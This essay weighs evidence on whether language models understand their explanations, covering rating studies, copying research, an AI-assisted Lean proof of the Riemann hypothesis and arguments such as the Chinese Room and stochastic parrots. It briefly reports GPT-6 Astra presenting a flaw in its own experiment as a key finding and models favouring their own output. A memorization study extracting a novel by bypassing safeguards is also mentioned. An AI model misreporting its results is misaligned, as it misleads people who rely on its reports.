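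The clinicians' ratings differed much more according to who they thought had written the advice. They could not tell who had written which advice, but 93.55 percent preferred whatever they thought an expert had written. Advice they took for an expert's had roughly 7 to 33 times the odds of a better rating, depending on which quality they were rating. It isn't clear whether they marked advice down because they suspected a machine had written it, or suspected a machine because they thought the advice was poor. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports a test that avoids some of this problem because the participants didn't know what the researchers were investigating. In it, 123 young people and 31 health professionals rated answers to real questions about young people's mental health, and ChatGPT's answers scored higher than those of professionals at a youth information service.

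Models do not always get better ratings than human experts. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 readers with a background in machine learning rated abstracts of published papers, each of which had three versions: the original, one that a model wrote from the full paper, and the model's rewrite of the original. Readers rated the rewrites highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the abstracts written from the full paper lowest. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and now old, so a current model might do better. The ordering still makes sense, because a model working from the full paper has to choose which results matter, whereas a model rewriting an abstract only has to improve the wording of what the human author chose.

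### Longer work

Current models still have trouble deciding what matters when nobody has decided for them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests models on the kind of work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round of eleven tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

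Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent when Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be cautious about the law study's ranking by Maverick.

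In the October round, GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a finding. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only a paragraph explaining the result might well accept it, because the mistake shows up only when someone checks how the experiment worked.

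Epoch's results don't show that models have got worse since the law study, because the two tests measured different things. In the law study, a professor had already chosen each question, which usually pointed to the relevant case or rule, whereas at Epoch the models had to find the question in the material. The professors also compared answers with each other, so an answer could win by being better than what a colleague had written in three minutes, even if the judge wasn't satisfied with it. Epoch graded against a fixed standard, and its staff would have sent back work that met 82 percent of it.

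Length matters too, because a long piece of work can fail at any step. Suppose a model has a 3.5 percent chance of a serious mistake in each short piece of reasoning, about the rate at which the law professors flagged its answers. If the mistakes are independent, it will get through twenty pieces without a serious mistake only 49 percent of the time. This is only an illustration of how the same system can look excellent in 90 words and unreliable over a day's work, since a flag isn't the same as a mistake and a model can sometimes catch its own errors. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes a compatible view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He writes that Fable 5.2 often works at an expert's level, and that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts.

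### Preference and understanding

The win rate doesn't measure how well professors understand their subject, and there is no good reason to treat it as a measure of understanding for models. The professor who won 2.96 percent of the comparisons teaches first-year contracts, and hardly anyone would believe that this person understands the subject far less well than Gemini does. Haste or a terse style is a much more likely cause of the low win rate.

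The answers themselves may still be evidence of understanding. On an ability-based account, the most relevant answers are those about invented facts, because they required applying a rule to a new case. The professors preferred the models' answers to these questions by almost the same margin as elsewhere. They also rarely flagged the models' answers as harmful. These results make it hard to maintain that the models produced only pleasant nonsense. On a model-based account, the answers are much less direct evidence, because the judges saw 90 words of text and not the process that produced it.

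Even on an ability-based account, one answer to one version of a case is a small sample. A professor who doubts that a student has understood the Alcatraz race can change the facts and ask what would follow if the swimmers were still on the dock, or if only one of them had heard the bullhorn. The judges couldn't ask either kind of author a follow-up question. The case also wasn't entirely new. Law teachers have long used a similar one, in which a man promises $100 to anyone who walks across the Brooklyn Bridge and withdraws the offer when the walker is halfway over, so a model's training data could have included many discussions of it.

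## Are the explanations new, or copied from what people wrote?

A model trained on many discussions of the Brooklyn Bridge case could answer the question about the Alcatraz swimmers by repeating a passage from one of them. It could also reword an old analysis, or work out a point that no earlier writer had made. A search for matching text will find the repeated passage, but it can't distinguish a reworded analysis from an original one, so showing that the content is new takes separate evidence.

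### New wording

To measure new wording, researchers cut a text into overlapping sequences of *n* words and look for each sequence in the training text. A text of *N* words contains *N* − *n* + 1 such sequences. If *m* of them occur in the training text, the overlap is

*m* / (*N* − *n* + 1)

and the remaining sequences are new. "Ice sinks in pure alcohol because alcohol is less dense than ice" has 12 words, so it contains eleven 2-word sequences and eight 5-word ones. Suppose all eleven of the short sequences occur somewhere in the training text, but only two of the long ones do. The sentence is then 0 percent new at *n* = 2 and 75 percent new at *n* = 5. A novelty figure means little without the value of *n*, or without a comparison with human writing, since people reuse phrases too.

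In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, and some smaller models. The models' text was less novel than people's in small structures, such as pairs of grammatically linked words, but at least as novel in large ones, such as the structure of a whole sentence. The models also sometimes copied long passages, a few of them more than 1,000 words.

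Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, got nearly the opposite result with the open Pythia models. The models' text was less novel than human text for sequences of more than four words, but more novel for shorter ones. Novelty fell as the models got larger and as token selection favored the most probable tokens more strongly, so results may well differ between models and settings.

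Most developers don't publish their training text, so other studies search the web instead. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) combined exact and near-exact matches of many lengths into one score, the creativity index, which is higher when less of a text matches. Professional authors scored 66.2 percent higher than models on average. Training on people's preferences lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1 percent, so it seems to make their phrasing closer to existing text.

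In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chat models ordinary tasks, such as writing a tutorial, that were closer to everyday explanations. Up to 15 percent of the models' output, depending on the model and the task, consisted of passages that also appear on the web. People's writing on the same tasks overlapped with the web far less. Most of the models' wording was still new, although in the worst cases the whole answer was already online.

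Models can also store long texts word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that this happens more with larger models and with passages that occur many times in the training text. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its safeguards bypassed, reproduced about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, while GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4 percent. The researchers were trying to extract memorized text, so we can infer little from these figures about how often an ordinary user receives any.

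The standard explanation of why ice floats is probably not stored word for word, because it appears in many different wordings, whereas every copy of a novel has the same one. A model can therefore learn the explanation entirely from people and still express it in a sentence that no one has written before. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee the same explanation. If you change "less dense" to "more dense" in a textbook sentence about ice, most of the words still match, but the explanation is now false.

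### Human habits of explaining

Models may also copy the form of human explanations without copying their words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) tested this idea in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, using GPT-4's answers to 200 instructions from a public dataset. They chose instructions whose answers might benefit from an explanation and left out requests for poems or very simple facts. Three raters judged each answer.

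At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the answers. Of these explanations, 79 listed contributing factors and 86 included illustrations such as examples. Only one relied on subjective criteria, and none was misleading. People explain selectively too. Someone who says that eating less beef helps the climate may mention methane from cattle and leave out deforestation. People also use illustrations, such as a pizza cut into 12 slices to explain 12 ÷ 4, even if they worked out the answer another way. GPT-4 tended to explain the same things the raters said they would explain to a friend, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.70.

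Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that models pick up these habits from the many human explanations in their training text. The counts are consistent with this, but the study didn't trace any explanation to a source. Later training to win people's approval could produce the same habits, since people like examples. The absence of misleading explanations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because raters may have missed some mistakes.

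Human explanations leave out whatever the listener is likely to know. "He wears shorts because he is in Malta" is a good explanation for someone who knows Malta is warm. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that a model may imitate this style without fully representing the concepts it leaves unstated. A reader who automatically fills in the missing fact won't notice whether the model could have supplied it.

### A table of every conversation

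A model might also copy by storing whole answers and looking them up. Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine later called Blockhead. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Blockhead would pass Turing's test, but all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. Block concluded that a system's answers alone can't show whether it is intelligent.

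No language model can be a Blockhead, because the table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

or about 10⁹⁴, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, so this figure exaggerates the problem. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings. That is about 17 million times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining text, and 20 tokens make only a sentence or so. A model that responds sensibly to sentences from all over this range has to build most of its answers from parts.

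This doesn't refute Block, whose argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle. It also doesn't show that a model's way of building answers involves more understanding than looking them up in a table. For example, a program with a list of 1,000 substances and the single template "X floats on Y because X is less dense than Y" can write 999,000 different sentences, most of which nobody has written before. If it fills in the blanks at random, about half of them will be false.

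If we add a list of densities, the program will get nearly all of its sentences right, and it won't say that ice floats in alcohol. But it can't explain why a steel ship floats, because that depends on the air inside the hull and not on the density of steel. Such a program stores far less than Blockhead and writes new, mostly true sentences, yet few people would say that it understands floating. A language model might be a vastly larger collection of patterns like this one, or it might have something better, and we can't find out which by counting possible strings.

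### A theorem with no known proof

The best evidence of new content comes from questions whose answers a model could not have read. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a project called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved, with solutions that have never been online. In the second round, experts refereed solutions by four AI systems for correctness and quality of exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The round used models that were available to the public in May 2026.

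Someone already knew the answers to those problems. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers, every zero of this function has real part ½ if the hypothesis is true. The zeros determine how far the primes stray from a smooth estimate of how many there are. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, however far one counts.

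On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A four-page announcement came with it, but no written version of the argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that exact statement, and several independent checking programs confirm that the proof is valid. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*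 (2026) reports another full check, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), outlines the argument. The hard part is a bound on certain weighted sums over primes. For any small positive number ε, the proof constructs sums that stay below *x* to the power ½ + 9ε throughout ranges that begin arbitrarily far out. The next step uses analysis to rule out zeros of the zeta function with real part greater than ½. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would eventually push the sums past the bound for ε = 0.01, where the exponent is 0.59, so no such zero can exist. The same argument excludes every other zero to the right of ½ if ε is small enough. The zeros lie symmetrically about the line at ½, so there are none to the left.

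Anyone with some training in number theory can follow the last two steps. Most of the difficulty is in the bound, which the proof gets from long chains of about √*x* constructions in modern number theory.

Claude didn't find all of this alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated work guided by an expert. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Outsiders can't tell exactly how much each contributed, but at least some of the decisive steps were the model's.

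The proof also draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites. It recombines published results, as every modern proof in the subject does, but the combination that settles the question was new. Claude could not have copied it, because no text contained it. Scott Aaronson made fun of the idea that models only repeat what they have read by titling a blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

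### Is it a proof if nobody can follow it?

Mathematicians had a certified theorem but no account of why it holds. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that just reading 17 million lines would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days. A written version would be about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, which is far too long for anyone to read. The figure of over 250,000 pages in Alpöge's announcement was a joke.

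Some people think that such an object shouldn't count as a proof. Cutts recounts that about a year before the result, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be a proof, because the point of a proof is to produce understanding. De Toffoli and Duede defend a similar view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs justify mathematical beliefs because people can grasp and share them. A reader who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

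This is a good account of what mathematicians value in proofs, but the point about trust is a weaker objection to Lean than it may seem. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check, as dozens of people did, instead of taking Alpöge's word for it. They do have to trust the checking software, but that software is far shorter than the proof, and several groups have written their own versions.

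Being readable doesn't make a proof correct, either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people, working with coding agents, translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Unlike this draft, the Lean proof did establish the theorem, although nobody had read it through.

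In an essay from August 2026, before the result, Tao suggests that authors should not publish a proof unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. A proof that no human can explain, he writes, "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Under this rule, the profession could decline to accept a proof without doubting the theorem. Tao thinks the most valuable stage comes last, when mathematicians restate a result in its natural form, connect it with related results and put it in textbooks. Persiflage, a number theorist, is enthusiastic about the proof in the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), but also insists that the goal is understanding and not a race to prove things "by button pressing".

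The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize, and the award may depend on the same distinction. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but refers to a "required state of rigorous human understanding" that is still to come. The institute acknowledges that it wrote its rules when formal checking was much less developed, but it still wants both correctness and the broad acceptance that follows from understanding.

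### Readable versions

Shorter and more readable versions began to appear almost immediately. On November 25, a group at Anthropic released an edition written with Claude. Published counts of its length differ, but *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) puts it at about 478,000 lines, less than 3 percent of the original. Reading it at Cutts's speed would take about 100 working days, assuming lines of the same length. Dehaye, a mathematician who had been working on his own shorter version, found that progress then nearly stopped. Contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes by November 27, but the number of declarations the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5 percent.

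Rubinstein has published a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical prose, written with Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the central bound and reduces the bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett also lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, drafted by Claude under Adriazola's direction, which states which steps it still assumes without proof. Both explain parts of the argument, but as of early December, a reader who wants to know why the central bound holds still has to rely on the Lean code for important steps.

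The Lean check doesn't cover the prose in these guides. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another result, OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. They found that the Lean proof released with it doesn't match the written one. A model translating a written argument into Lean may repair or replace it, so the theorem can pass the check even if the written explanation is wrong. Someone has to check separately that the explanation gives the reasons the formal proof uses.

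A new result from a model can also come with a readable explanation. In August 2026, Claude found a smaller new result about the zeta function and, according to Anthropic, volunteered to write up its findings as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the result and, according to the paper, took responsibility for communicating it. The November proof is far longer, which is probably a large part of why it lacks readable prose.

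### How much novelty proves

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that models can do more than reproduce what people have already written, but it is less clear evidence of understanding. Because Lean rejects invalid steps, a system can propose many steps, keep those that pass and build on them without knowing why the whole proof works. Evolution similarly produced eyes, without any understanding of optics, by keeping variations that helped.

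This comparison is flawed because the space of possible proofs is far too large for blind search, for the same reason that Blockhead's table is too large to build. Something in the system had to pick out promising steps in mathematics that nobody had explored. It is hard to see how it could have done so without tracking some real relations between the objects involved, which is much of what a model-based account requires. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the checker had to reject. A proof found in a dozen attempts would suggest a much better grasp of the subject than one found in ten million. Tao complains that developers often don't disclose the number of attempts, the amount of human help or the computing cost.

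The dispute about whether people can follow the proof doesn't settle the matter either, because readers may fail to understand something that its author understands well, as students often do. The more relevant test is to apply Tao's rule to Claude and ask it for the expert-level talk, to see whether it can say which steps of the proof contain the main idea, which are routine, and what would fail if one were removed. The shortened edition suggests some ability of this kind, since Claude helped to cut the proof by more than 97 percent. But Alpöge had said he expected most of the original to be unnecessary, so much of that cutting may have been easy.

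## Why do some hold that a model understands nothing it writes?

Some philosophers and linguists hold that running a program, or learning from text alone, can't produce understanding. They would not change their minds even if Claude gave a flawless talk on its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for this view more than forty years ago. He aimed it at programs that could do far less than a language model.

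### The man in the room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale built programs that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same kind of answer by using a stored "script" of what normally happens in restaurants, and some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

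In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded by imagining himself doing the program's work. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not know that any of them are about a hamburger.

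The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning roughly like this:

1. If the right program is enough for understanding, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So the right program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's more general point is that a program works only on the form of symbols (their syntax), and that form doesn't determine what they mean. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes from a university in Illinois, explains that this is because the same formal system allows endlessly many interpretations. For example, the formula ½ab² gives the distance an object falls if a stands for gravity and b for time, but the energy of a moving object if a stands for mass and b for speed.

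Searle claims that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding, so replacing Schank's scripts with a neural network would make no difference. The man in the room would have more arithmetic to do, but he would still not understand Chinese. Searle does accept that machines can understand, since he calls brains machines, and he allows that other materials might do what brain tissue does.

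The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system might understand Chinese, including the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. The man only does the job of a computer's processor, so he doesn't need to understand Chinese himself. Searle answered that the man could memorize all of it, do the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

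This last step assumes that if something inside a man's head understands Chinese, the man does too. The philosopher Jack Copeland denies this. Parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them on paper. David Cole and Ned Block argue that memorizing the rules would produce something like multiple personality. In a later version of the story, Searle has the man unknowingly answer "blue" to a question about his favorite color, though he may prefer red. Cole uses similar questions to argue that the answers aren't the man's own, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands them.

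Searle objects that the only reason to believe in this second understander is that the answers are good, and that whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. He is right that the reply doesn't prove that the system understands. But Searle claimed to have shown that it doesn't, and the man's ignorance isn't enough to show that.

Intuitions about what such a room would be like are also hard to trust. A model with 100 billion internal numbers does roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic for each token. At one step per second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low to see.

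Searle's view has an awkward consequence. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, so that the person would go on talking exactly as before. If the chips lacked whatever special powers Searle thinks brain tissue has, the person would at some point stop meaning anything by the words, and no conversation could reveal when.

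### Words that lead only to other words

Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, asks how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not just to the people who read them. He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words you can't read, because you lack grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies the idea to statistical learning, arguing that a system whose internal representations connect only to one another doesn't represent what its symbols mean, even when its output seems appropriate.

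Unlike Searle, Harnad thought his problem had a solution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he aimed it only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to word-like symbols. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution, which begins with sensory representations that let a system tell inputs apart and sort them into kinds. These representations ground a basic set of words, which can be combined to define the rest. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes". On this view, a system can learn most of its vocabulary from text, as long as it learns some words through its senses.

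The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned the worry into an argument about training. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

where *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. *M* consists of pairs, such as the words "Open the window!" and the wish to have a particular window opened. To understand is to find the intent, given the expression, and intents concern things outside language. A language model, as they define it, trains only on predicting strings of text. Its data therefore contain expressions but no intents, and they conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

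Bender and Koller illustrate this view with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and poses as one of the two. It manages small talk with the remaining islander. But when she sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" because it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When a bear chases the islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

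Bender later put the reader in the octopus's place. She asked whether you could learn to understand Thai if you knew none and were alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time and every book except those with pictures or with writing in another language. You could learn which characters tend to follow which, but she thinks you could get further only by using something you already knew, such as by recognizing the layout of a familiar text.

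### Is there enough in the text?

Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, objects that Bender and Koller's definition of meaning already contains their conclusion. If meaning requires something outside language and the data contain only language, no experiment could show that a model had learned meaning. The objection is a little unfair, because people often work out things that are missing from their data. Astronomers have never had a sample of a distant star, but they can tell from its light what it is made of. So Bender and Koller need a further premise, which they do state, that text doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct what its writers were talking about. This premise is much less obvious than the rest of their argument.

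Text clearly contains some of that information. Suppose the Thai books include many sentences of the form "A floats on B" about five substances with different densities. Without knowing any of the words, you could discover that these sentences put the five in a fixed order, which would be their real order of density. There are 120 ways to match the five unknown words to five substances you know, and if you also knew which word meant "floats on", only one would fit. If you didn't, you couldn't tell whether the order was by density, age or price. Every further pattern in the books rules out some of these readings, but nobody has shown that enough text would rule out all the wrong ones.

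Gyges cites a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues that found that networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images represent things in similar ways, and that the similarity grows with scale. This would be surprising if text contained only habits of wording. But the finding doesn't settle whether a network's vector for "coconut" is about coconuts, because two sets of representations can share a structure without being about the same things.

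Some of Bender and Koller's expectations were wrong. They thought that the octopus could keep up the deception only by memorizing infinitely many replies, much like Blockhead, because people always have new things to say. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that they also thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Gyges describes how an early GPT-4, apparently trained only on text, succeeded at the sort of task that the octopus was supposed to fail. It worked out a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, putting the eggs on the book in three rows of three and the laptop on top of them.

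Bender and Koller could answer that the task doesn't require meaning after all, as they already do with translation. They admit that their conclusion would seem to be in trouble if models trained on separate texts in two languages, without paired sentences, learned to translate as well as other systems. But they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. One could say the same about catapults and stacks of eggs, but then the octopus story would no longer predict anything.

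### Borrowed reference, cameras and tools

Many philosophers now think that what a word refers to depends partly on its history, not only on what is in the speaker's head. A child who has overheard the name "Aristotle" once can ask who Aristotle was. The question is about Aristotle because the name reached the child through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may refer in the same way, since the people who wrote its training text belong to such chains.

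This is a good reply to the claim that a model's words can't be about anything. It gives less reason to think a model understands those words, because the child who asks about Aristotle refers to him while knowing almost nothing about him. It also leaves open whether a model uses the name as a member of the community or only reproduces it, as a tape recorder would.

Another reply is that the octopus no longer resembles the models people use. Bender and Koller say that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training combined text with some other record of what speakers meant. They also accept that unit tests, which state what a piece of code should output for a given input, provide partial grounding. According to Gyges, every major model since GPT-4 has trained on images or other non-textual data as well as text, and developers also reward models for code that passes tests. Many models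 can now run a program and read the result, which lets them check their claim that it would work against evidence from outside their own text, such as a crash.

Searle argued that a robot whose computer receives pictures from a camera and moves its arms and legs would still not understand anything. If the man in the Chinese room did the computer's work, the pictures would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and he wouldn't know that a camera had sent them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered that a man passing notes inside a robot is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, and that it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong. Fodor admitted, though, that nobody knew which kind was right.

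Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, develops the doubt about images into a broader argument. In Durt's terms, "co-text" is the text around a word, while "context" also includes everything else that gives the word meaning, such as the situation and what people are doing in it. Durt argues that a model doesn't understand what words mean because they have meaning only in context and the model has access only to co-text, even when that text encodes a video.

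Durt argues mainly against Christopher Manning, a computer scientist who thinks that knowing how words connect to one another is already some understanding. Manning's example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has never seen or heard one, but learns that it is like an oboe, knows part of what the word means. Durt replies that this works only because the person already understands words like "oboe". Durt adds that even babies understand something of the situations around them before they know any words, whereas a model starts with no such understanding.

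Even so, Durt denies that models merely parrot people. Co-text can make up for missing context remarkably well, because its patterns come from people using words in real situations. Much of the practical disagreement with Manning is then about how far co-text can replace context, which we can find out case by case.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance. They argue that training gives a model information only about how pieces of text combine, so any meaning in what it writes must come from readers, who automatically look for a person with something to say. In WHYY's *Artificial voices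 sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender calls the phrase "stochastic parrots" a way to make vivid the idea that these systems don't understand.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" for at least seven different claims and can switch between them when the evidence goes against one. Some mean that a model is a Markov chain, a process that chooses the next word using only a fixed number of previous words. This is strictly true of any model that can take in only a limited amount of text, but it matters little because the definition allows any amount of computation between reading those words and choosing the next. Critics usually have in mind a record of which words have followed which, and that record would have to be impossibly large, like Blockhead's table.

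Others mean that a model's competence is brittle and will fail on unfamiliar problems. According to the post, the models' success in research mathematics has seriously weakened this claim. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has since made it harder to defend. A model may still be brittle in one subject and not in another.

In a November 2024 lecture, Bender also said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*. Someone who guesses on 100 exam questions with four options each will get about 25 right and almost never more than 40. If Bender meant chance in this sense, even GPT-4's bar exam score is enough to refute the claim.

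She may have meant that a model is right only because the true continuation happened to be the likely one. That is a fair description of pretraining, which penalizes an improbable truth as much as an improbable falsehood, but a poor one of training in which a program checks the answers. Training on explanations falls somewhere in between, because it rewards explanations that raters approve of.

The anonymous essay *Language Models and Meaning* makes a subtler version of the argument. "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true by definition, while "a scalpel is sharp" is a fact about scalpels. The essay argues that a text-trained model can write both sentences but can't tell these two kinds of truth apart, since each sentence is just a probable string. But people write about blunt scalpels and not about scalpels that aren't instruments, so the difference does show up in text. We can also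 ask a model whether a scalpel could be blunt. A good answer would be evidence that the model can draw the distinction, though the essay argues that we read our own understanding into such answers.

Mitchell returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in a 2026 post called "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot". According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell doesn't apply the phrase to AI systems as a whole, and defends it as a warning against treating programs as people. A chatbot that searches the web and runs code is plausibly such a system, so the phrase wouldn't apply to it. With this restriction, the phrase is easier to defend but no longer supports the sweeping claims many people use it to make. The warning makes sense whether or not models understand anything, since a system could understand density and still not be a person.

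### Who stands behind the explanation?

A rather different argument comes from the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who connect meaning with giving and asking for reasons. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. It is as reliable as a person, but it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to believe that the thing is colored, or as a reason to give up the belief that it is green. A person who says the same words takes on a commitment to what follows from them. Applied to language models, the argument goes like this:

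1. To explain something is to commit oneself to claims, which means defending them when challenged and withdrawing them when the defense fails.
2. Only someone whom others can hold to such commitments can take them on.
3. Nobody can hold a language model to anything.
4. So a model produces text in the form of an explanation, but it doesn't explain.

The first premise fits ordinary life well. If a law professor gives a student a wrong answer about the swimming race, the student can complain, and the professor owes a correction. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians accepted a similar duty for Claude's smaller result about the zeta function. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* makes the related point that readers assume fluent text comes from someone accountable for it, when with a model there may be no such person.

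Models do, however, defend and retract claims in conversation, and we can test whether they do so for good reasons. Suppose a model says that ice floats because it is less dense than water, but gives the wrong figure for the density of ice. We might correctly object to the figure or, in another conversation, wrongly insist that ice is denser than water. Let *g* be the share of good objections after which the model withdraws the disputed claim, and *b* the share of bad ones. A system that keeps track of its reasons should have a high *g* and a low *b*. A system that always gives in has *g* = *b* = 1, and one that never does has *g* = *b* = 0, so *g* − *b* is zero for both.

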